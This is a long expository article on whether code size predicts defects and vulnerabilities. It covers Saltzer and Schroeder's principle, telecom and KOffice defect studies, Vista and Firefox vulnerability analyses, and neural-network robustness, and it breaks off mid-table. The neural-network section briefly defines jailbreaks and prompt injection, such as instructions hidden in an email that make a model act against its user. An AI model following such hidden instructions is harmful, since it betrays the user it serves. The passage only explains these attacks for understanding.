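# Whether mechanism size predicts vulnerability in software and in neural networks

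## The claim that smaller mechanisms are safer, and how size is measured

Economy of mechanism is a principle of computer security under which engineers keep the parts of a system that enforce protection as small and simple as they can. It owes its standing to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. They put it first among eight design principles, called it already well known, and worded it as "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." Researchers have tested whether size predicts vulnerability in software by counting mistakes in pieces of code of different sizes, and in neural networks by attacking models of different sizes.

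Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the principle on the grounds that ordinary use does not expose security flaws. People notice when a spreadsheet adds a column wrongly, but an error that opens a path to another user's files can go unnoticed for years, because people doing normal work do not try to read files they have no right to. Finding such errors requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which succeeds only if the design is small and simple. In exercises on many general-purpose systems up to that time, testers had managed every time to write programs that obtained information without authorization. Levchenko (2017) still reproduces the page with this argument in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university security course.

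### Two claims in one principle

The 1975 argument is about checking. It does not state that a larger program has more flaws, though most readers have taken that claim to be part of it. *Design Principles* (2002), a textbook chapter, gives both reasons: a simple design leaves fewer possibilities for error, and testers have fewer components and cases to work through. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* keeps only the reason about testing and validation.

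One of the two claims can be true without the other. A team might write a very large program so carefully that it has few flaws, but nobody could confirm this. A small program might be full of flaws that a reviewer finds in an afternoon. Small code is also not always simple, since a short piece of code may be intricate, and the textbook's definition mentions only simplicity.

The principle also applies to the size of a system's trusted computing base, which is all the code that can break the system's security if it is wrong. Much of that code usually sits in the kernel, the core of an operating system, which runs with full control of the hardware. A monolithic kernel, such as Linux, contains the drivers (programs that operate devices such as a network card), the file systems and the networking code, so a mistake in any of these can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel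 leaves these jobs to isolated ordinary processes, which makes the trusted computing base smaller even though the computer may run as much code as before.

### Counting flaws

A defect, which some studies call a fault, is a mistake in a program that makes it behave wrongly. In software, a vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use to break a security rule. Researchers often count vulnerabilities by their CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Counts of defects and vulnerabilities include only those that somebody has found, so they depend on how many exist and how hard people have looked.

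Size nearly always means lines of code, because lines are easy to count, but the measure is loose. *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012) explains that one researcher may count every newline character while another counts only the lines for which the compiler generates machine code. Many studies compare modules, which are separately maintained parts of a program, such as files, classes or software units.

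A researcher who has counted defects can report either the number in a module or the defect density, which is the number per thousand lines. The two measures are useful for different purposes. Suppose a module of 200 lines has 4 defects, a density of 20, and a module of 5,000 lines has 25 defects, a density of 5. An engineer with time to read a thousand lines will find more defects in code like the small module, but an attacker who needs only one way in has more to choose from in the large one.

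A simple formula connects the two measures:

D = a·S^b

The number of defects D can be related to size S by D = a·S^b, where the constant a sets the overall level and the exponent b describes how fast the number of defects grows with size. Dividing both sides by S gives the defect density, a·S^(b−1). Koru, El Emam and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of relative defect proneness*, fitted a relation of this form to the modules of an office suite. They used the rate at which developers fixed defects as D, because they could not count undiscovered defects.

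To see the exponent's effect, suppose a 100-line module has 2 defects, or 20 per thousand lines, and grows to 1,000 lines.

| Exponent b | Defects at 1,000 lines | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 32 | 32 |

When b is 1, the number of defects grows in proportion to size and the density stays the same. When b is above 1, each line in the large module is more likely to be wrong than a line in the small one. When b is between 0 and 1, the large module has more defects but a lower density. In the example, the number of defects more than triples while the density falls from 20 to 6.3, which could mislead a reader into thinking the large module is safer. A larger module would have no more defects than a smaller one only if b were zero or negative.

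Published estimates of the exponent b differ. *Power-laws and the Conservation of Information* describes earlier data-fitting as showing at least linear growth throughout, which means b is 1 or more. Koru and colleagues found exponents below 1 in all ten programs they studied.

The disagreement matters in practice because programmers often hear that they should break large modules into small ones. If size causes defects and b is 0.5, ten modules of 100 lines contain 20 defects in total, while a single module of 1,000 lines contains 6.3. If b is 1.2, the single module is worse, with 32 defects. These comparisons depend heavily on the assumption that size is the cause. Programmers do not divide code at random, and nobody can tell from a fit to existing modules what would happen after a split. Under the same assumption, leaving code out altogether lowers the number of defects for any b above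 zero.

Plotting defect density against size can also mislead. If every module had two defects regardless of its size, the density would be 40 per thousand lines for a 50-line module and 2 for a 1,000-line module. The plot would fall steeply only because the same number of defects was divided by more lines. In the 1990s several researchers made plots of this kind, saw a U-shaped curve, and advised programmers to write medium-sized modules. Koru and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by El Emam, dismiss those optimum sizes as artefacts of the arithmetic. Plotting the number of defects against size avoids the problem.

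### The cost of checking

The best measurements for the claim that more code is harder to check come from formal verification, where engineers write down exactly what a program must do (the specification) and then write a computer-checked proof that the program does it. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the formal statement it proves. A statement ten times as large needs a proof about a hundred times as large. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the finding is based on 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results used to build a larger proof.

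In that relation, however, size means the size of the statement, which a program's length measures poorly. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by microkerneldude on verified operating systems, illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. A proof might show only that the output is in order, but a function that ignored its input and always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. A stronger proof would also show that every number in the output occurs in the input, and a still stronger one that each number occurs equally often in both. The proof gets longer at each step while the code stays the same. For the microkernel seL4, engineers wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand for 8,500 lines of code, which microkerneldude attributes largely to how much the specification requires.

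If the effort of verifying a system is proportional to the square of its size S, then verifying k pieces of size S/k takes k·(S/k)², or 1/k of the original effort. The reduction is smaller in practice because the specifications of the pieces usually add up to more than the specification of the whole, and someone must also prove that the pieces work together. Even a small kernel can be hard to verify. In seL4 nearly everything depends on nearly everything else, so microkerneldude doubts that splitting it would have reduced the effort much.

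Human review shows a similar but rougher pattern. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) of Google compared changes to the Android operating system and found that larger changes generally take longer to review and that developers have to undo them more often. This holds for both programming languages in the comparison. However, longer reviews for larger changes do not establish whether each line takes more effort in a large change than in a small one.

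AI has recently made checking software take much less human effort. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general coding agent one lemma at a time and up to thirty attempts at each, with the proof checker's error messages as feedback. Without expert help, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Earlier automated systems for the same proof checker had proved roughly 12 to 48 percent of their targets, most of which were easier. Experts had already stated the lemmas, so deciding what to prove remained human work.

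Searching for flaws has also become cheaper. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. A program's size is therefore a weaker excuse for not inspecting it than it was in 1975. However, the kernel may still contain other flaws, and finding so many in one very large program is roughly what one would expect if larger programs contain more flaws.

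### Neural networks and their parameters

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a long list of numbers, its parameters. The code that runs it is short and consists largely of multiplication and addition. It turns an input into numbers, combines these with the parameters in layer after layer, and produces an output. Developers choose the number of parameters, which is the usual measure of a network's size. A training procedure then sets their values by running the network on examples, measuring the error, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

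An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat". A language model takes text and outputs a continuation. Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. To make a chat model, they train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, and they add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Developers often release a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes with similar design and training.

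No one can trace a neural network's failure to a particular line of code, so for networks, vulnerability means a tendency to produce the output an attacker wants on inputs chosen for that purpose, called adversarial inputs. For an image classifier, the input may be a photograph with changes too slight for a person to see that switch the label from "cat" to something else. For a chat model, it may be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse, perhaps by presenting the request as part of a story. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. Robustness is how well a network keeps its intended behaviour on adversarial inputs. Developers can increase it through adversarial training, in which they attack the network themselves and train it on the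 results.

The usual measure of a neural network's vulnerability is the attack success rate, which has two forms that are easy to confuse: the share of attempts that succeed, and the share of attacked examples on which the attacker gets the wanted output at least once. If each attempt at a harmful request works 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the attacker tries 20 times, the rate per attempt is 5 percent and the rate per request is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Both rates are proportions that cannot exceed 100 percent, rather than counts or densities of flaws, so the formula for defects cannot be applied to networks without changes.

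Lines of code and parameters both measure size, but adding parameters does not add places where somebody could have made a mistake, as adding lines does. A programmer writes a line to do something, and a reviewer can check whether it does. Training sets all of a network's parameters together, and no parameter has a specification of its own, so a value such as 0.0137 cannot be called a mistake. Safety training also usually changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so two networks of exactly the same size can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to attack.

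Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designs small enough for a person to read in full, but that reason for small designs also applies less well to neural networks. In a controlled test of language models with up to 14 billion parameters, even the smallest had 7.6 million. Reading them all would reveal almost nothing about how the model responds to a hostile prompt, which researchers mostly learn by attacking it.

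### Confounding

Comparisons of size in both software and neural networks are subject to confounding. Large programs differ from small ones in more than length, and if one of those other differences affects security, a researcher can mistake its effect for an effect of size.

Android's developers have written about five million lines of code in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in all of it, which the team caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. At those rates, a C++ component of 5,000 lines would contain five such vulnerabilities, compared with one in all the Rust code. Comparing the two by length alone would therefore suggest that larger programs are safer. The comparison between languages is also imperfect,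 because the figure for C and C++ is historical and people have had longer to search that code.

Age is another confounder, and so is popularity, because a widely used program attracts more attackers and researchers, who find more of its flaws. Careful review can have the opposite effect, making large programs look safer, when a company assigns its best reviewers to its largest and most important product. Comparisons between neural networks have similar confounders. A large chat model may have been trained on different pretraining data from a small one, been released a year later, or received far more safety training because more people were going to use it. Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, though the developer may still have trained the larger models on more text. To isolate size, a researcher has to hold the data, the training and the attack fixed and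 vary only the number of parameters, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial chat models.

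## Defects and module size in telephone exchanges and office software

Comparing modules within a single product avoids several of these confounders, because one organisation writes them all, usually in one language, and tests them using the same procedures. Some of the most detailed comparisons come from telecommunications companies, whose engineers record which module they corrected for each defect.

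### Two releases of an Ericsson exchange

In the best known of these studies, *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (2000), Fenton and Ohlsson examined two successive releases of Ericsson's telephone switching software. They took a random sample of new and modified modules from each release, with 140 modules and 1,669 defects in the first and 246 modules and 3,646 defects in the second. Most of the modules had between 1,000 and 4,000 lines. Fenton and Ohlsson separated the defects that testers found before release from those found in tests at customers' sites and in the first year of operation.

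They then checked a list of common beliefs against the data. Five concerned size. One was that smaller modules are less likely to fail. The other four were that a module's length predicts its number of defects before release, its number of defects after release, its defect density before release, and its defect density after release. The data gave limited support to the belief about the number of defects before release and none to the other four.

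In the first release, 20 percent of the modules contained 60 percent of the defects that testers found before release. Length alone does not explain this, because those modules made up only 30 percent of the code and had about 3.5 times as many defects per line as the other modules. The defects found after release were even more concentrated. All of them were in 10 percent of the modules, which made up 12 percent of the code.

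Fenton's summary of the study, *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* (1999), describes lines of code as a reasonable predictor of the number of defects in a module but a very poor predictor of defect density. It also states that size does not explain the number of defects in any significant way. The two claims about the number of defects are hard to reconcile unless longer modules tend to have somewhat more defects, but most defects in the worst modules have causes other than length.

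Modules with no defects after release contained 93 percent of the pre-release defects in the first release and 77 percent in the second. Fenton interpreted a high pre-release count as more often a sign of thorough testing than of bad code. If so, a long module with many recorded defects may just be one that testers examined closely.

### Two replications

Two later teams repeated the study on other telecommunications software. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) used three projects for consumer products, written mostly in C at one site. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) used five consecutive releases of the software in an Ericsson mobile switching centre, a product more than 30 years old that runs in hundreds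 of exchanges.

Both teams calculated the correlation between a module's length and its number of defects. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.

| Study | Modules | Defects | Correlation of length with defects | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 140; 246 | 1,669; 3,646 | not given | 6.4; 6.6 |
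| Andersson and Runeson | 45; 90; 90 | 1,558; 4,045; 2,419 | 0.38; 0.05; 0.62 | 0.9; 1.8; 0.7 |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 302; 179; 217; 71; 71 | 5,369; 3,563; 4,032; 1,523; 4,037 | 0.30; 0.23; 0.06; 0.37; 0.08 | 2.6; 2.4; 1.7; 2.5; 4.3 |

Module length accounted for about 38 percent of the variation in defects in Andersson and Runeson's third project, but almost none in their second. They concluded that they could neither confirm nor disprove the original result on size, but Galinac Grbac and colleagues rejected size as a way of identifying the faulty modules.

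Defects found earlier in testing predicted later defects much better than module size did. In the five Ericsson releases, the number of defects found in a module during the first stage of testing correlated with the number found in the next stage at between 0.82 and 0.96. Both replications also contradicted Fenton and Ohlsson's result about modules that had no defects after release. These modules contained 13 to 36 percent of the defects found before release in Andersson and Runeson's projects, and 2 to 26 percent in the five Ericsson releases.

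The 2013 correlations may understate the effect of size. Galinac Grbac and colleagues included only modules with reported defects, so if the defect-free modules were mostly short, the sample left out part of the relationship between size and defects. They also measured the length of the whole module, although programmers might have changed only a small part of it for that release. They mention a study by Mohagheghi and Conradi of another large telecommunications product, which found only a weak correlation between length and defects overall but a strong one among non-reused components. When Galinac Grbac and colleagues correlated ranks instead of raw numbers, which limits the influence of a few huge modules, the correlation rose in four of the five releases, to as much as 0.49.

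Even so, a rank correlation of 0.49 is a poor basis for deciding which modules to test. *Predicting fault-prone software modules in telephone switches*, an earlier study of 130 modules, describes a prediction model built from design documents before coding started. The 20 percent of modules that the model ranked as most fault-prone contained 47 percent of the defects, while the 20 percent with the most defects contained 60 percent. In that study, lines of code predicted defects no better than any of four measures taken from the design.

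The same 2013 study found that defect densities stay of the same order of magnitude from release to release and from one setting to another. This is compatible with the finding that size is useless as a predictor, because the density of a whole release depends only on the average number of defects per module and the average number of lines per module. In the first four Ericsson releases, the average module had between 18 and 21 defects and, judging by the densities, roughly 7,000 to 11,000 lines, which gives between 1.7 and 2.6 defects per thousand lines. Shuffling the defects among the modules at random would not change these densities. A manager could therefore use the size of the next release to forecast roughly how many defects testers will find, but not which modules they will find them in.

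The densities in the table run from 0.7 to 6.6, almost a tenfold range, so "the same order of magnitude" is also a generous description. Within a single stage of testing, the densities of the five Ericsson releases differed by up to a factor of four.

Galinac Grbac and colleagues also grouped modules by length and saw no pattern in the defect densities, but there may be one. In four of the five releases, modules above 20,000 lines had the lowest density of any group. In the first release, they had 1.05 defects per thousand lines, against 3.44 for modules below 5,000 lines. At those densities, the long modules still had more defects each, with an average of at least 21 against at most 17 for the short ones.

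Studies of open-source software have found similar results. For Eclipse, a widely used programming tool, Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite rank correlations between length and defects of 0.41 to 0.46. Vranković and Galinac Grbac repeated the analysis on 12 releases each of two Eclipse projects in *Replication of Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions on Open Source Software System* (2018). Their results agreed with those of the earlier studies, except in how defect densities before and after release behaved.

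### Repeated repairs in KOffice

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow each other, but not the rate at which one grows with the other. Koru and colleagues estimated that rate, the exponent b in D = a·S^b, for the ten programs of KOffice, a free office suite. The programs are written in C++, and each module was a class, a unit of code that groups data with the operations on it.

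The team followed every class from April 1998 to January 2006 and started a new record, with the current length, each time somebody changed it. Programmers were constantly lengthening, shortening and deleting classes, so a snapshot from a single day would have paired many defects with the wrong length. A change counted as a defect fix if the programmer's note contained "bug", "fix" or "defect". In a sample of 100 notes, this rule matched a human reader's judgment 97 percent of the time.

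To analyse the records, Koru and colleagues borrowed Cox regression from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how a characteristic such as age changes a patient's risk of dying at a given moment. In KOffice the event was a defect fix, which can happen to the same class many times. The model for class i at age t is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t)·Sᵢ(t)^b

where λᵢ(t) is the rate at which programmers fix defects in the class, Sᵢ(t) is its length at that age, and λ₀(t) is a baseline that covers everything else that changes with age. Comparing two classes of the same age means dividing one rate by the other. The baseline cancels, which leaves (S₁/S₂)^b, so nobody has to know what the baseline is. The team also gave separate baselines to classes with no earlier fixes, 1 to 5, 6 to 25, and more than 25, so that it compared each class only with others that had a similar history.

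| Program | Defect fixes | Exponent b | Effect of doubling a class's length on its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krita (painting) | 2,961 | 0.414 | × 1.33 |
| KSpread (spreadsheet) | 1,789 | 0.474 | × 1.39 |
| Kugar (business reports) | 112 | 0.555 | × 1.47 |
| KFilter (file conversion) | 1,142 | 0.583 | × 1.50 |
| KPresenter (presentations) | 608 | 0.590 | × 1.51 |
| Karbon (vector drawing) | 1,242 | 0.592 | × 1.51 |
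| KChart (charts) | 98 | 0.656 | × 1.58 |
| KWord (word processing) | 1,932 | 0.740 | × 1.67 |
| Kivio (flowcharts) | 377 | 0.786 | × 1.72 |
| Kexi (data management) | 106 | 0.843 | × 1.79 |

For nine of the ten programs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent lies entirely below 1. For Kexi, which has just 106 fixes, the interval lies entirely below 1 only at 85 percent confidence.

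Grouping the classes by earlier fixes probably lowered the exponents somewhat. Long classes accumulate fixes faster, so the model soon compares them with other classes that have had many fixes, and the exponents leave out some of the effect of length.

Koru's team had earlier found an even weaker effect in Mozilla, the family of programs that includes the Firefox browser. The risk of a fix rose by 44 percent for each unit of the natural logarithm of class length. One unit corresponds to a class about 2.72 times as long, so 2.72^b = 1.44 and b is about 0.365. Doubling a class's length therefore multiplies its risk by 2^0.365, or about 1.29. A class half as long has 1/1.29, or about 78 percent, of the risk, so two such classes together have about 1.55 times the risk of the original class.

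Short and long classes probably do different work, so this result, like any fit to existing modules, does not show that cutting a class in two would raise the number of defects by 55 percent. A short class may connect two difficult parts of a program, while a long one may hold hundreds of lines of routine screen layout, which would be no more difficult if it were split up.

Koru and colleagues mention one way that splitting modules could do some harm. Interface defects, where one module makes a wrong assumption about another, may be about equally common in short and long modules, so each new module would add its own share. Counting rules can exaggerate this effect, however. If a study counts a defect once for every module it touches, as the 2013 Ericsson study did, splitting a module can raise the count without adding any mistake. The Shape of Code, in *fault density*, reproduces figures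 for three releases of one product in which programmers could correct between 77 and 85 percent of defects by changing a single module, while the rest required changes to two or more.

The exponents are more useful for deciding what to inspect, which does not require knowing what causes the defects. Koru and colleagues tried this on two commercial systems, assuming reviewers had time to read about a fifth of the code. In ACE, a telecommunications framework with 174 classes, 11,195 lines and 192 defects, starting with the shortest classes would have covered 160 percent more defects than starting with the longest. In an IBM database system of 185,755 lines, reading the shortest classes first would have covered about 3,100 of the 7,824 defects, compared with about 700 for the longest. The calculation assumes that reading time depends only on the number of lines, so reviewers would gain less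 in practice if every class, however short, takes some time to understand.

### The search for a best module size

The researchers who saw a U-shaped curve in their plots of defect density disagreed about the best module size. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) collected the recommendations, which included 83 statements or 225 lines for Ada, 100 to 150 lines for Pascal and Fortran, 400 for an assembly language and 877 for Jovial. The software researcher Les Hatton proposed in 1997 that 200 to 400 lines was best in any language.

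Hatton attributed the pattern to the limits of short-term memory. People can keep only about seven items in it, so a programmer can grasp a component that fits and makes more mistakes in one that doesn't. According to Pipitone's 2009 blog post *Paper: Reexamining the fault density-component size connection*, defects in Hatton's model grow logarithmically with component size up to the memory limit and with the square of size beyond it. Very small components would also do badly, because they use the memory inefficiently. Pipitone liked the attempt to find a cause but thought the argument about small components too thin to be convincing. A year after proposing the model, Hatton went further and called any programming method that divides a system into many small components "fundamentally wrong".

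The falling half of the curve, however, can come from the arithmetic alone. The following modules are invented.

| Lines | Defects | Defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 60 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 200 | 3 | 15 |
| 400 | 2 | 5 |
| 800 | 5 | 6.25 |

The number of defects shows no trend over the first four rows, but the density drops from 60 to 5. In the last row, a few extra defects in a single module raise the density again. The 400-line module has almost as many defects as the 50-line one, but someone who looked only at the right-hand column might recommend modules of 400 lines.

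Rosenberg demonstrated the problem in 1997 with simulated data. As El Emam and colleagues describe it, density came out negatively correlated with size whatever distributions of sizes and defects the simulation used. They also give an approximate formula, by Chayes, for the case in which defects and size have nothing to do with each other:

r ≈ −V_S / √(V_D² + V_S²)

Here r is the correlation between density and size, and V_S and V_D are the standard deviations of size and defects, each divided by the corresponding mean. If V_S and V_D are equal, r is about −0.71, so density and size can be strongly correlated even when defects and size are unrelated. The approximation is less accurate for very lopsided data, but it is reason enough not to draw conclusions from the weak negative correlations between size and density, from −0.10 to −0.22 before release, in the two replications of Fenton and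 Ohlsson's study.

El Emam and colleagues illustrate the mistake with smoking. The death rate from lung cancer rises steadily with the number of packs smoked per day. Dividing that rate by the number of packs gives a U-shaped curve that is lowest at about three-quarters of a pack, which wrongly implies that this is the healthiest amount to smoke.

The comparison is persuasive but not quite fair, because programmers have to divide a fixed amount of work among modules, while nobody has to divide a fixed number of cigarettes among smokers. Defects per line is therefore a sensible measure for programmers. Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density*, makes a related objection in an updated set of slides. If the number of defects in a module does not depend on its length, long modules do have a lower defect density, even though dividing by length creates the correlation.

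Malaiya's own model shows what a genuine best size would require. It gives a module of S lines

D = p + q·S + r·S²

defects, where p stands for interface defects that every module has regardless of length, q for ordinary mistakes per line, and r for mistakes that arise when lines interfere with one another. The density is then p/S + q + r·S, which is lowest when S = √(p/r). With the illustrative values in the slides, the lowest point comes at about 141 lines. Without the term r·S² the density would keep falling and no size would be best, so the claim depends on whether defects start to grow faster than length once modules become long.

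Dividing by length alone cannot make defect density rise steadily with size, so a sustained rise would be evidence of a real link between the two. Malaiya reproduces such a rise from Withrow's study of 362 Ada modules in a military communications system. Density was 1.8 defects per thousand lines in modules of 161 to 250 lines, then climbed from 5.2 to 8.3 across the four groups of longer modules. Those groups contained 125 modules, too many to dismiss the rise as a few unlucky cases.

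El Emam and colleagues looked for the same effect in three other systems and did not find it. The systems were a C++ telecommunications system with 83 classes, ACE with 174, and a Java word processor with 69. They counted a class as faulty if it had caused at least one failure in actual use. For each system they fitted one statistical model in which risk rises smoothly with size and another in which it changes at a threshold. Adding the threshold did not improve the model for any system, whichever of four measures of size they used. With so few classes they could have missed a modest effect, but Hatton's theory predicts a large one, and the limit of human memory it relies on should affect any team's code. The KOffice exponents, all below 1, are also evidence against the theory. Withrow's modules may have had a best size, but the case for a medium size that suits every language is weak.

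### Size behind other measures of code

Engineers have proposed many measures of code that are meant to capture more than its length. One is coupling, the number of other classes that a class depends on. Another, weighted methods per class, counts the operations in a class, sometimes giving complicated ones more weight. Researchers usually judged these measures by whether classes with high scores had more defects. But classes that do more tend to be longer, so a measure might predict defects only because it correlates with length.

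El Emam and other colleagues tested this in 2001 on the same 174 classes of ACE. They fitted two models for each measure, one using the measure alone and one that also included lines of code. Coupling, weighted methods and a measure of how many operations a class can set off each predicted faulty classes when used alone, but none did so significantly when lines of code were included. A 2011 post on the software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory, *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object oriented metrics*, said that code size accounted for all of the significant variation.

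Evanco disputed the conclusion in 2003, objecting that adding size to such a model can make it internally inconsistent. In 2014 Zhou and colleagues used a different test on six open-source systems and again found that size accounted for much of the relation between the measures and defects. In *Does class size matter?* (2021), Tahir, Bennin and colleagues studied 23 Java systems with 11,444 classes, 2.5 million lines and 6,603 defects. They estimated how much of each measure's relation with defects is mediated by size, and repeated every calculation on 5,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the estimates varied.

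By their criteria, size had a consistent effect of this kind only for coupling. For the other measures, the results varied between systems. They advise researchers to test the role of size in their own data instead of assuming it.

The criteria Tahir and colleagues use probably make their disagreement with El Emam look larger than it is. In Mylyn, an Eclipse project, all six measures in the analysis predicted the number of defects when used alone. Once the model included size, four of them had no significant relation of their own with defects, but their indirect relation through size remained significant, as El Emam had reported. Tahir and colleagues count these four as cases where an effect of size is unlikely, because their procedure requires a measure to keep some relation of its own. The usual interpretation is that size accounts for most or all of the relation in such cases. In other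 programs, the measures remained better predictors after the model allowed for size. In Xerces, which processes structured documents, the number of operations a class can set off still predicted defects.

These results do not show that length is a strong predictor of defects. In one of the two datasets that Tahir and colleagues used, which covers five large open-source projects from Eclipse and Apache, the rank correlation between lines of code and defects was between 0.13 and 0.42. The results also do not show that complexity is harmless. A complicated task may lead programmers to write more lines, and a model that holds length fixed then removes part of the effect of complexity too.

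### Whole programs

Size predicts defects better when the comparison is between programs. Coverity, a company whose software searches source code for likely mistakes without running it, scanned a range of open-source projects and found a correlation of about 0.72 between program size and the number of defects. The number of defects grew roughly linearly with size, but nearly half of the variation between programs remained unexplained. An automatic scan examines every line in the same way, so the result does not depend on how hard testers worked on each project. But the scan can recognise only certain kinds of mistakes, and some of its reports are false alarms, which also increase with program size.

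Defects can grow linearly with size across programs but more slowly with module size inside KOffice, because programs grow largely by gaining modules. If a typical 100-line module has 2 defects, a program with 50 such modules has 100 defects and one with 500 has 1,000, regardless of how many defects a longer module would have. This rough proportionality lets engineers apply a defect density to an entire kernel such as Linux. It also suggests that leaving out a feature removes about an average share of the defects.

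## Vulnerabilities and file size in Windows, Firefox, the Linux kernel and web applications

Code with an average share of a program's defects may not have an average share of its vulnerabilities. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015) explain in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* that most defects stop a program from doing what its users want, whereas a vulnerability lets it do more than it should.

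Known vulnerabilities are also scarce. By April 2009 the US National Vulnerability Database listed 66 for Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code, or about one for every 600,000 lines. At the densities Fenton and Ohlsson found in Ericsson's exchange, 600,000 lines would contain almost 4,000 defects.

Popularity also distorts the records, because people search widely used programs harder. Suppose two programs contain 50 vulnerabilities each, and researchers find 40 percent of them in the popular program but 4 percent in the obscure one. The public record would list 20 for the first and 2 for the second. Uneven searching can also distort comparisons between files. The record will exaggerate the effect of length if reviewers spend most of their time on long files, and understate it if they avoid long files as tedious.

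In *Security of Open Source Web Applications*, Walden, Doyle and colleagues (2009) found signs of this bias in fourteen web applications. The number of vulnerabilities in the national database rose with an application's popularity (rank correlation 0.53) but did not correlate with the density of suspected vulnerabilities that an automatic scanner reported in the code.

### Weak correlations in Windows Vista

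In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) compared the binaries, or compiled files, that make up Windows Vista. They counted a binary as vulnerable if Microsoft had changed it in a security update after release. They correlated the number of vulnerabilities in each binary with measures that earlier researchers had used to predict ordinary defects.

| Measure of a binary | Rank correlation with vulnerabilities |
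|---|---|
| Number of edits during development | 0.292 |
| Lines of code | 0.281 |
| Complexity (number of independent paths through the code) | 0.276 |
| Engineers who had edited it and since left Microsoft | 0.270 |
| Engineers who had edited it and were still there | 0.261 |
| Lines added, changed or deleted | 0.254 |

All of these effects are small by the usual convention. The effects for the number of edits and the number of lines are also far too close to show that one matters more. The measures overlap, since a long binary gives engineers more to edit.

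When vulnerabilities are this rare, even a strong effect can produce a weak correlation. Imagine 500 files of 100 lines, one of them vulnerable, and 500 files of 1,000 lines, ten of them vulnerable. A long file is then ten times as likely to be vulnerable, in proportion to its length. But 490 of the long files and 499 of the short ones have no vulnerability, so the rank correlation between length and vulnerability is only about 0.09. The Vista correlations therefore show that length is a poor way to pick out vulnerable binaries, but they do not show how much it raises the risk.

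Zimmermann and colleagues also tried to predict which binaries were vulnerable. They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the binaries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Median precision, the share of flagged binaries that had vulnerabilities, reached 0.67 for the best groups of measures. Median recall, the share of vulnerable binaries that the model flagged, never rose above about 0.2.

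Median recall doubled to 0.40, with a precision of 0.60, when the team dropped all these measures and used only a list of the other binaries that each one relied on. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the list indicates what a binary does. Binaries that connect to the internet rely on some of the same components and are more likely to have vulnerabilities. If that explanation is right, a binary's exposure to attackers is a better guide than its length, though the team did not measure exposure directly.

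### Files and lines in Firefox and Red Hat's kernel

Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, studied the source files of two open-source programs, the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial version of Linux. Each program had more than two million lines of code. For the kernel, the team traced 258 vulnerabilities reported between February 2005 and July 2008. In each program, fewer than 1.4 percent of the files had needed a security fix.

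The team collected 28 measures of complexity, churn and developer activity. The complexity measures included the number of lines. The churn measures covered how often and how much programmers had changed a file, and the developer activity measures covered how many people had worked on it and how closely they worked with others. In both programs, 24 of the 28 measures differed between vulnerable files and the rest in the direction the team expected.

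Models that combined the three groups flagged over 80 percent of the vulnerable files and fewer than 25 percent of the others. Because most files are not vulnerable, this still produces many false alarms. In a program with 10,000 files, 100 of them vulnerable, a model that caught 85 and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the other 9,900 would raise 2,376 false alarms, and only about 3.5 percent of its warnings would be right. Shin and colleagues report a precision below 5 percent for every model. For one Firefox release, the combined model flagged 2,640 files, which would take one engineer more than seven years to inspect at one file a day.

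Reading the flagged files is still better than choosing at random, which requires reading about 85 percent of all files to find 85 percent of the vulnerable ones. The combined models needed only about a quarter. Shin and colleagues report that the models reduced the number of files to read by over 71 percent, but the number of lines by only a little over 28 percent, because they mostly flagged long files. In one Firefox release, the 2,640 flagged files were 24 percent of all files but, judging by the reported reductions, held about 60 percent of the code. The average flagged file was therefore almost five times as long as the average unflagged one.

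The separate results for the groups of measures in Firefox are more informative about size.

| Measures in the model | Files flagged | Share of all lines in those files | Lines saved compared with random choice |
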